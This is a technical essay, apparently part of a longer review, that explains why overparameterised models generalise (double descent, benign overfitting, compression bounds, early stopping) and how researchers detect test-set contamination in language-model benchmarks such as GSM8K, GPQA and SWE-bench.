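The experiment is close to a direct measurement of another standard quantity in capacity theory, Rademacher complexity:

complexity = E[ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or -1, chosen by coin flip, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, also +1 or -1, and E is the average over the coin flips. If the class can match any sequence of flips, the result is 1 and the bound on the gap is useless.

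The result on random labels undermines one possible defense of the classical account, that the training procedure reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable models formed a simple class, their training error would have to be close to their true error. Training error on random labels would then have to be high, but it was zero.

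The usual precautions against overfitting also do not explain the good results on true labels. Data augmentation and weight decay together reduced Inception's test error only from 14.3% to 11.0%. Architecture had a much larger effect than these precautions or the parameter count. A fully connected network with slightly more parameters than Inception and the same training error had a test error 33 percentage points higher.

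Retraining a model on shuffled labels shows whether its training error is informative. If the training error still reaches zero, then zero training error on the real labels is no evidence that the model learned anything general. A nearest-neighbour classifier also reaches zero on shuffled labels, because it reproduces any labels it is given. Some traditional methods therefore had this problem before deep learning made it common.

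### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

In the classical view, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases, because small models underfit and large ones overfit. Belkin and colleagues tested models beyond the size at which they fit their training data exactly and found that test error fell again, a pattern they named double descent.

Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model that combines N randomly drawn, wave-like functions of the pixels. These functions are the model's features and stay fixed, while least squares fits only the weights that combine them. As N increased from a small number, the test error traced the U-shaped curve. It peaked at the interpolation threshold, N = 10,000, where there are as many features as examples and the model can only just fit them all. The model there was useless as a classifier. Beyond the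 threshold, the training error stayed at zero while the test error fell, eventually below the bottom of the U.

With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). A small example shows why extra features then help. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, but noise makes the only training label 0.3, and every feature is +1 or -1 at random. A model with no features predicts 0 and is always right. A model with one feature can fit the label only with a weight of size 0.3, so it is wrong by 0.3 on every new case. A model with 100 features can fit the label with weights of size 0.003 each. On a new case, their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical error is 0.03.

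This explanation doesn't require a deep network, or even learned features. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to modern networks and to training time. It defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches roughly zero training error, on average. Unlike a parameter count, this number goes up with longer training. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that increasing this complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of examples n, and may increase test error when the two are about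 equal. They have no principled definition of "roughly zero", and they cannot yet predict how wide the range is in which test error may increase.

*Deep Double Descent* reports the test error of image classifiers of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. The error peaked where the networks could just fit the training set. Without the added label noise, the peak shrank to a plateau on CIFAR-10, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. More data can also bring a model to the point where it can only just fit its training set. For some sizes of translation network, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training sentences made the test results worse, because the model could easily fit the smaller set but only barely fit the larger one.

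Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent rarely matters in practice. Studies of how language models improve with size generally show no second descent, and theory does not predict one when training is properly regularised, meaning that it penalises or limits complicated fits. Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had, which would make the ordinary U-shaped curve the better guide there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as proof that larger models always generalise better.

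Part of the apparent conflict with the classical U-shaped curve also comes from plotting test error against the number of parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead measures how complex a network's predictions are on unseen inputs, and finds that bigger networks need not be more complex by this measure. The results no longer conflict with the U-shaped curve when complexity is measured this way. Linear regression, random features and similar models have been explained rigorously, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory is still missing.

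Testing a model at one size does not show whether a larger or smaller one would do better. If the training error has only just reached zero and the labels are noisy, both are worth trying.

### Fitting noise without much harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well, like the rule that stored the three noisy readings and predicted y = x everywhere else. Bartlett and colleagues describe such a model as the sum of a simple component, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" component, which fits the noise but has little effect on other predictions.

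Linear regression with the smallest-norm weights can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict well, but only if the data vary strongly in just a few directions and the remaining variation is weak and spread over a very large number of directions. Suppose the true answer is +1 or -1 and one strong feature equals it. Add 10,000 weak features, each +0.01 or -0.01 at random, and 100 training labels with noise of typical size 0.3. The smallest-norm fit reproduces all 100 labels exactly. It gives the strong feature a weight of about 0.99 and uses the weak ones to absorb the noise, and its typical error on new cases is only about 0.04. If all the features were equally strong, the fit would also spread the signal thinly across thousands of irrelevant features, and the model would predict badly.

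Some evidence supports the conjecture that deep networks work the same way. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels. By the end, all three fitted the correct and the changed labels about equally well. The test loss rose and then fell again only in the largest network. In the smallest, it rose and did not recover. Three networks are a small sample, but they show that a network can fit noise perfectly whether or not its test loss recovers.

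Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that any of this is special to deep learning. One of his examples is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a line, the fit with the lowest penalty is a line, and the coefficients of the higher powers stay near zero. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and fits them perfectly. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it penalizes complicated solutions without forbidding them. He also fitted CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a traditional method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It fitted the training labels without error even after he had altered some of them, and its test accuracy declined gradually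 as he altered more, much as Zhang and colleagues had found with networks.

These examples show convincingly that zero training error and surplus parameters are poor evidence of overfitting in traditional models too, provided the fitting method favors simple solutions. In Wilson's view, neural networks differ mainly in that they learn their own features. The comparison of training and test error does not depend on whether a model does this.

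### Bounds from compression

Wilson also argues that theory from before the deep learning boom already explains why such models generalise. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class for everything it could fit. An alternative is to assign each possible model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 - δ, every model satisfies

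R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n )

R is the true error, R̂ is the training error, Δ is the range of possible losses (1 for an error rate), n is the number of independent examples, and the logarithms are natural.

The proof starts with one model fixed in advance. The chance that its training error is too low by more than ε is at most exp(-2nε²/Δ²). If each model is allowed a failure probability of δ · P(h), the total for all models is at most δ. Setting exp(-2nε²/Δ²) equal to δ · P(h) and solving for ε gives the square-root term.

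One way to choose the weights is to fix a file format in advance and give a model that compresses to b bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ, which makes log 1/P(h) about 0.693b. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) has a bound on the gap of √(69,318/2,000,000), or about 0.19. A model that compresses only to 10 million bits has a bound of 1.86, which is useless because the gap between two error rates can't exceed 1. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a huge network gets a good bound if it compresses well, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often compress better after training.

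This bound can distinguish real labels from random ones. A random choice among ten classes takes 3.32 bits to record, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, and a model that reproduces all of them will almost certainly not compress to much less. With n = 50,000, the bound is then at least 1.07, so it does not understate the network's true error of 90%. On the real labels, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a more refined bound of the same family to prove, at 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%. To reach the same limit with the simple formula, the network would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, even if it made no training errors.

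Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but not the explanation. The classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small gap, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts are based on the simplicity of a single model, such as a small norm or a short description, and they know of no comparable theorem linking that to good generalisation. A model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The compression bounds do apply to single models, but they are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen format. That is an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think calling it "simplicity" makes it look like a general principle.

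The two-weight model for cows and camels supports their point. Starting from zero, gradient descent reached the solution with the smallest norm, which classified a cow on sand as a camel. If the ground signal had been a third as strong as the shape signal instead of three times as strong, the smallest-norm solution would have drawn 0.9 of its prediction from the shape and classified the cow correctly. Choosing the smallest norm therefore gives the wrong rule in one case and the right rule in the other, even though the cases differ only in their units.

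Despite the objection, the bound is still valid as a check on a finished model. Someone who fixes the format first, then trains a network and compresses it to 100,000 bits, can rely on the figure of 0.19 without knowing why the network compressed so well. But the bound does not explain why networks trained on real data so often compress well, so it cannot be used to predict whether the next one will.

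### When early stopping still works

Early stopping means ending training when the error on held-out data stops improving. It applies to training time the same idea as choosing the model size at the bottom of the U-shaped test error curve. Double descent complicates early stopping because the held-out error may rise and later fall again.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that how test error changes during training depends on how easily the network can fit its data. For networks too small to fit the training set, test error kept falling, so stopping early had no benefit. For medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was the right choice. For large networks trained with noisy labels, test error fell, rose and fell again, sometimes ending below its first minimum.

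The experiment by Kubo and colleagues shows what happens in between. Their largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 passes through the data. From then until about pass 7,000 it fitted the wrong labels too, and the test loss rose. Only after that did the loss come down. Stopping near pass 100 would have captured most of what the correct labels had to teach at about 1% of the cost of waiting for the second descent to begin, and the smallest network had no second descent even after a million passes. (In grokking, a related effect seen mostly on small artificial tasks, test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached 100%.)

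Early stopping is less certain to help when the labels are clean. Zhang and colleagues found that it could help when they had switched off other regularisation, but did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10. A cautious modeller can save copies of the network throughout training, continue for as long as the budget allows, and keep the copy with the lowest error on a validation set, which is data held out for such choices.

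Early stopping matters more for diffusion models than for classifiers, because a classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still be useful, while a diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly could only copy its training images. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and they are trained to recover training images from noisy versions. For a finite training set, the function that does this with the lowest possible loss outputs a weighted average of the training images, and using it at every step until the noise is gone produces one of those images.

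The doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes the training of image-generating models as a race between memorisation and generalisation. Networks large enough to memorise their training images first learn to produce new ones, and only later start copying. Stopping training before the copying starts gives a model that generalises even though it has the capacity to memorise every image, and a larger training set leaves more time to do this. Early stopping therefore works well for these models, for a reason that has little to do with noisy labels.

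### What a small gap certifies

The bound used for compression also shows why held-out error is much stronger evidence than any argument from a model's size. A finished model is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, so we can set P(h) = 1, and the term log 1/P(h) disappears. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the true error exceeds the test error by at most √(3.0/20,000), or about 0.012. This limit is the same for a straight line and a network with a trillion parameters. By comparison, the compression bound was 0.19 even with a million examples and a 12.5-kilobyte model.

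The margin grows only slowly as more models are compared. If someone tries 1,000 models and reports the one with the lowest test error, each model gets a weight of 1/1,000 and the margin rises to 0.022.

The calculation covers only the average error on cases from the same source as the test set. A model that is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the cases loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The rule that sorts cows from camels by the ground they stand on would compress to very little and pass both kinds of check. A language model can have almost no gap between training and test error and still recite passages of its training text. The margin of 0.012 also depends on the 10,000 images being new to the model. If some of them, or close copies, were in the training set, the test error is partly a second measurement of the training error, and we would expect a small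 gap even from a model that had memorised everything.

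## Checking that the test set was unseen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Suppose a model answers a share a of unseen questions correctly and a share m of the questions it has trained on. If a share c of the test was in the training data, its expected score is

score = (1 - c)·a + c·m

With a = 70%, m = 95% and c = 20%, the score is 75%. An investigator can't tell from the score alone whether the five extra points are a real improvement. If they know which items leaked, they can score the model on the rest and recover the 70%, provided the leaked items were no easier or harder than the others. Finding the leaked items is the hard part, especially for a language model compared with a hospital's table of patients, where it is much easier.

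### Checks on tables and small collections

The simplest traditional check is to look for rows that appear in both the training and test sets. An analyst sorts the table to find exact duplicates, then looks for near-duplicates, such as one patient entered under two spellings or one photograph saved at two sizes.

Splitting the rows at random is not enough when several of them come from the same person. Suppose each patient has five X-rays and a random 20% of all the images go into the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, so about 99.8% of test images show a patient the model has trained on. A network that recognises a pacemaker or an unusual rib can then repeat that patient's diagnosis from the training data. Splitting by patient prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. For forecasting, modellers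 split by time, training on records up to a certain date and testing on later ones.

Analysts also look for features that predict the outcome too well. In a table for predicting pneumonia, a column called "antibiotics given" might achieve an AUC of 0.99 because doctors fill it in after the diagnosis. Such a column leaks the diagnosis into the inputs of both the training and test sets, even if no test row appears in the training set. To find these columns, analysts rank each one by how well it predicts the outcome on its own, then check when the highest-ranked ones were recorded.

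Two of these checks work just as well for a deep network because they examine only the data. Someone training an image network on 10,000 scans from known patients can still remove duplicates and split the data by patient. Only the third check needs named features. Whether the data was collected for a task or gathered from the web makes a larger difference than whether the model is deep.

### Why web-scale text defeats them

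Web text contains many copies of the same material, and it has no patient numbers to split by or columns to rank. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new benchmarks (published test sets that many developers use) quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file can still train on the copies. A model can also pick up test items indirectly, by training on text that another model produced.

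Splitting by time is still useful, but only if a question was really new on the day it appeared. The AIME is an American mathematics contest that developers often use as a fresh test. Anand (2026) mentions in *How Much Is Left Matters* that similar versions of several problems from the 2025 contest were online before it took place. For most commercial models, outsiders can't see the training data.

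Developers who publish their data can also miss a leak. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports such a leak in the training data of Soofi S, a language model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The team meant to include reworded questions from only the training parts of 25 benchmarks, which their software selected by name. But GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training part, and the site that hosts it labels the whole test "train" by default. The software therefore selected the test questions, and reworded versions of them went into the training data in English and German.

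During the training phase that included these questions, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on a programming benchmark and 9.0 on science and mathematics questions from another test, so the GPQA-Diamond curve looked normal. All the reworded benchmark questions made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Measuring how much of the 11.1-point rise came from learning and how much from leakage would require retraining the model without the leaked questions.

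Members of the public found the leak by reading the published dataset. The developers withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. They also found the same labelling problem in three more benchmarks, which they had not used for evaluation. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) adds that Ellamind, a partner in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test data it had withheld. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ellamind staff were also on the core team that built the model.

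### Searching the training text

Researchers have five main ways of testing a language model for contamination. The choice often depends on what access the investigator has.

| Test | What the investigator needs | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training text | Single items |
| Published order against shuffled order | The probabilities the model assigns to text | The whole test set |
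| Completing a partial item | The text the model produces | Single items |
| Change in confidence after seeing other items | The probabilities the model assigns to text | The whole test set |
| Freshly written twin | The model's answers, and people to write new items | The whole test set |

A text-overlap search checks whether a test item shares a run of consecutive words with the training text. Anand did this for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the public training data of the language model OLMo 2. A 15-word run from the middle of the problem appeared in the training data for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough, and a 25-word run appeared for 77 of 219. Most of these matches were in collections of mathematical text. A large sample of general web pages contained only 8.1% of the 15-word runs.

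Matching on short runs of words causes false alarms. The seven words "Express your answer as a common fraction" occur 6,519 times in the same training data, and most of those matches may have nothing to do with the test. Requiring longer runs misses reworded items. For example, "A train covers 60 km in 40 minutes. What is its speed in km/h?" and "At what speed in km/h is a train moving if it needs 40 minutes for 60 km?" are the same question, but their longest shared run is three words. After the GPQA leak, the Soofi team began to screen training data for shared runs of words and to check against a hand-made list which part of each benchmark is for training. The list is probably the more useful precaution, since the leaked questions had been reworded and half of the problem was in German translation.

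*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) extends the idea of a close variant to text that works like extra samples from a benchmark. It reports that the open training data of the model Olmo 3 include such text for major reasoning benchmarks. Training on it can raise a benchmark score without an equal gain in reasoning elsewhere. This is a problem when people read the score as a measure of general reasoning. In traditional machine learning it would not be considered a fault, because the training set is supposed to come from the same source as the test set.

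Finding a test item in the training text also doesn't show that its presence raised the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect directly with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and an arbitrary private list determined which was right, so no model could work it out. Singh trained two versions of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared each task's scores between the version that had seen its answer and the one that had not.

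Seeing the answers in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language, from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or code around the same problem. A leaked answer can therefore help with a version of the question that a text search would not match. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the gain on ordinary benchmarks, because the model saw each answer 64 times in training and had no other way to find it.

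### Testing the finished model

Without the training text, an investigator has to look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use the order of the items. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which, whereas a model that has never seen it should not assign that order a higher probability than any other.

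In its simplest form, the test computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model assigns the published order of a test set a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce this result only 1% of the time. Few other contamination tests have a known false alarm rate. Oren and colleagues could detect a test set of 1,000 examples in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, even when the set appeared only a few times in the training data.

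The guarantee fails if the creators sorted their questions by, for example, topic or difficulty, because a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test will also miss a leak if the training data contained the questions singly or in a different order, as reworded copies often do. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks, reports contamination in every 7-billion-parameter model it covers except the base version of Gemma. The two studies tested different models on different benchmarks, so both results may be right.

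A simpler test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it produces the rest. This test is popular with outsiders because it needs only the model's text output. Anand measured how often it goes wrong, using seven open models. The 2026 AIME problems served as a control because all seven models were older than the contest. None of the models completed a control problem exactly when given the first 40% or 60% of it, but they completed 6.2% exactly when given the first 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and a model can guess such an ending without having seen the problem.

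Looser scoring makes this worse. Many studies count a completion as a match if it shares most of its words with the original in the same order. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared by this standard to recall 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Stock phrases accounted for only 21% of all such matches, although Anand had expected at least 30%. More often, the first part of the particular problem determined how it would end.

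To correct for this, Anand compared each completion with those from unrelated models. If all the models finish a problem the same way, its ending was probably predictable. Over the whole benchmark, the correction reduced the figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and to 1.6% or less for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. The corrected results are fairly convincing evidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen some of the problems. Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of an item, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and requiring an exact match.

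A negative result is much weaker evidence. According to an earlier study that Anand cites, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. DeepSeek trained that model further, and the resulting model completed only 2.6%. The second model may still have benefited from having seen the problems even though it could no longer recite them, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Another approach is to put several items from a benchmark in the prompt and measure how the model's confidence in a further item changes. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the examples usually help because they show the model the topic and format. On a memorised one they add little, and they may even interfere with recall, so a small or negative change is a sign of contamination. But a model that has trained on many similar questions also has little to learn from the examples, and a model that is already nearly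 certain cannot become much more confident. A new benchmark in the same style is therefore a necessary comparison. (Membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in the training set, asks a related question about one text at a time.)

### Writing a twin of the test

In the remaining test, people write new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible, and the investigator compares the model's scores on the two sets. This requires no search for traces. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They called the new set GSM1k.

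The researchers put most of their effort into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Their writers, who used no language models, produced 2,108 problems with set numbers of solution steps. The researchers discarded every problem for which a second person got a different answer, and others that failed a quality audit. From the remaining 1,375, they kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier.

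In the published paper, the worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues had put the largest drop at 13 points in the summary they released in May 2024, and Al-Lawati and colleagues still repeat that figure in 2026. With test sets about the size of GSM8K's (1,319 problems) and accuracy near 80%, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points either way. An 8-point drop is well outside that range, but a 2-point drop in one model could be due to chance. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k, and that consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single drop.

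The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both sets. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the old problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model also showed no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a is almost as high as m in the formula at the start of the section, so contamination barely changes the score whatever the value of c.

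A model whose score drops on new problems can still solve many of them. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

A drop does not prove contamination either. If leaked problems were the whole cause, models that assign a high probability to the text of GSM8K should show the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate relationship, with exceptions. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they assigned the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A drop may also occur because developers collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

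*Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes looking for contamination in a model's activations, also raises the possibility that the new problems are harder in some way that nobody matched. It suggests checking whether a classifier can use superficial features to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching has worked, at least for those features.

### Recalled fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench

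SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from a public Python project and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark that found two problems.

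To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so from a task's identifier alone. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples and not a count, so it does not show how much the exposure affected their scores.

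The other problem was faulty tests, which would exist even if no model had ever seen the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A model that failed all 82 tasks and solved every other one would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

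The two problems interact, because a model trained on the original fix can supply the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess at which version of the software had introduced it. Good programmers also know the release notes of the software they use, so this case is weaker evidence than a recited fix. Still, passing a test that requires an unguessable detail is a useful sign of contamination.

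OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its method had found fewer and milder cases of recall and no complete fix reproduced word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

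This second audit looked for faulty tasks, not contamination. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the automated review found only 531 to be sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Part of the excess is explained by broken tasks whose tests accept an incomplete fix. For the rest, the models may have guessed the missing details or recalled them.

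### Private tests and open problems

Zhang and colleagues kept their GSM1k test private so that models would not be trained on it, but they had to send the questions to commercial developers' servers to test those developers' models. They held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) gives little evidence about whether keeping a test private helps. The study examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, but there was no meaningful difference between public and private ones. Only four of the 60 were private, too few to reveal anything except a very large difference. Saturation also differs from contamination. A private test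 becomes saturated when several models get good at it without having seen the questions, and a leak that raises one model's score above the others makes a public test look less saturated.

Their measure is also sensitive to a choice about sample size. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

S = exp(-R²), where R = (s₁ - s₅) / standard error of the difference

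Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions and scores of 90% and 88%, this gives S = 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. Using the actual number gives S = 0.13, which they class as low. The ranking of benchmarks changes much less than the classes do, so the comparison between old and new benchmarks is more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

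Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a compromise between public and private tests. Instead of each question's text, the test's creators would publish the internal values that a language model computes when it reads the question. That model can continue from those values to an answer, but ordinary training requires the text. Other models would need the values translated into their own internal form, and a poor translation would make the benchmark worse.

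Some questions had no known answer when the model was trained, so the model can't have memorized one. For example, AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026. Computers can check such proofs step by step, so grading them doesn't require an answer key. The models could still have drawn on published partial results, and a few successes on selected problems don't give an error rate.

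### Using one test set many times

Choosing a model by its test score can make that score too high, even if no test item enters the training data. The model that scores best is partly lucky, which is why the margin on the test error had to grow when someone picked from 1,000 models. If a team tests 100 models with a true accuracy of 80% on the same 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 83%. Contamination tests would correctly find nothing, because the team used the test set to choose a model, not to train one. This problem affects linear regression as much as deep networks.

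Reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice than the arithmetic suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the study that inspired GSM1k, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is why GSM1k's builders took such care to match the difficulty of the original test.

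Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants there can repeatedly check their scores on one test set, while a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The scores on the two sets mostly agreed. One likely reason is that competing models tend to get the same examples wrong, so 100 models have far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score.

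A model's score can drop on a twin test because of contamination, repeated use of the old test, or both. The training text and the record of how the team chose its model help identify the cause. A fresh test set used only once is enough to get an unbiased score if the cause was repeated use, but if it was contamination, the fresh set also has to be kept out of the next model's training data.

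## Measuring how much a prediction depends on one training example

The average error on an unseen test set does not show which predictions depend on memorized examples. A more direct check is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see whether it still predicts that example correctly. In linear regression, a formula gives the result without retraining, but for a deep network, researchers have to train thousands of networks or accept an approximation.

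### The exact answer in linear regression

Each prediction that a least-squares model makes for its training data is a weighted sum of the observed values. A point's leverage, h, is the weight of its own observation in its own prediction. If h is 0.8, raising the observation by 1 raises the prediction there by 0.8. For a straight line fitted to n points with mean input x̄,

h = 1/n + (x - x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ - x̄)²

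As Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out, leverage depends only on the inputs and grows as a point moves away from their mean. Lecture notes from Purdue show how it gives the leave-one-out residual, meaning the residual at a point after refitting without it. If the ordinary residual is e, the leave-one-out residual is e/(1 - h). For the line in the three-point example:

| Point | Residual e | Leverage h | Leave-one-out residual |
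|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | -0.15 | 0.833 | -0.90 |
| (1, 1.3) | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.45 |
| (2, 1.7) | -0.15 | 0.833 | -0.90 |

Without (0, 0), the line passes through the other two points and predicts 0.9 at x = 0. The squared values in the last column average 0.61, which is the cross-validation error found earlier with three separate fits. The line depends least on the middle point, even though that point has the largest ordinary residual.

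The leverages sum to the number of fitted parameters, which is two for the line and three for the quadratic. Since no leverage can exceed 1, the quadratic has leverage 1 at all three points and fits them exactly, whatever their values. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, describe a leverage of 1 as meaning that one parameter is dedicated to one observation. The leave-one-out formula then becomes 0/0, so, like cross-validation, it can't test the quadratic.

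Hoaglin and Welsch also predicted the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 6 had the largest residual, but removing it changed the coefficients only about a quarter as much as removing beam 1 or beam 4. Beam 4 had the highest leverage, 0.604. Neither of its measurements was extreme, but it was dry while the other light beams were moist. Because the features have names, an analyst can see why the beam matters and go back to check it.

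### Memorisation as a difference between two probabilities

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, applied the leave-one-out idea to classifiers:

memorisation score = P(correct label, example in training) - P(correct label, example left out)

The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. If networks trained with a certain photograph of a bobsled label it correctly 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, its score is 0.78. A typical photograph scores close to 0 because the network can learn its label from similar photographs.

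The average score over examples and possible training sets equals the expected generalisation gap. A network with no training errors and a test error of 25% therefore has an average score of about 0.25. The gap between training and test error indicates how much label memorisation there is overall, and the individual scores indicate which examples are memorised.

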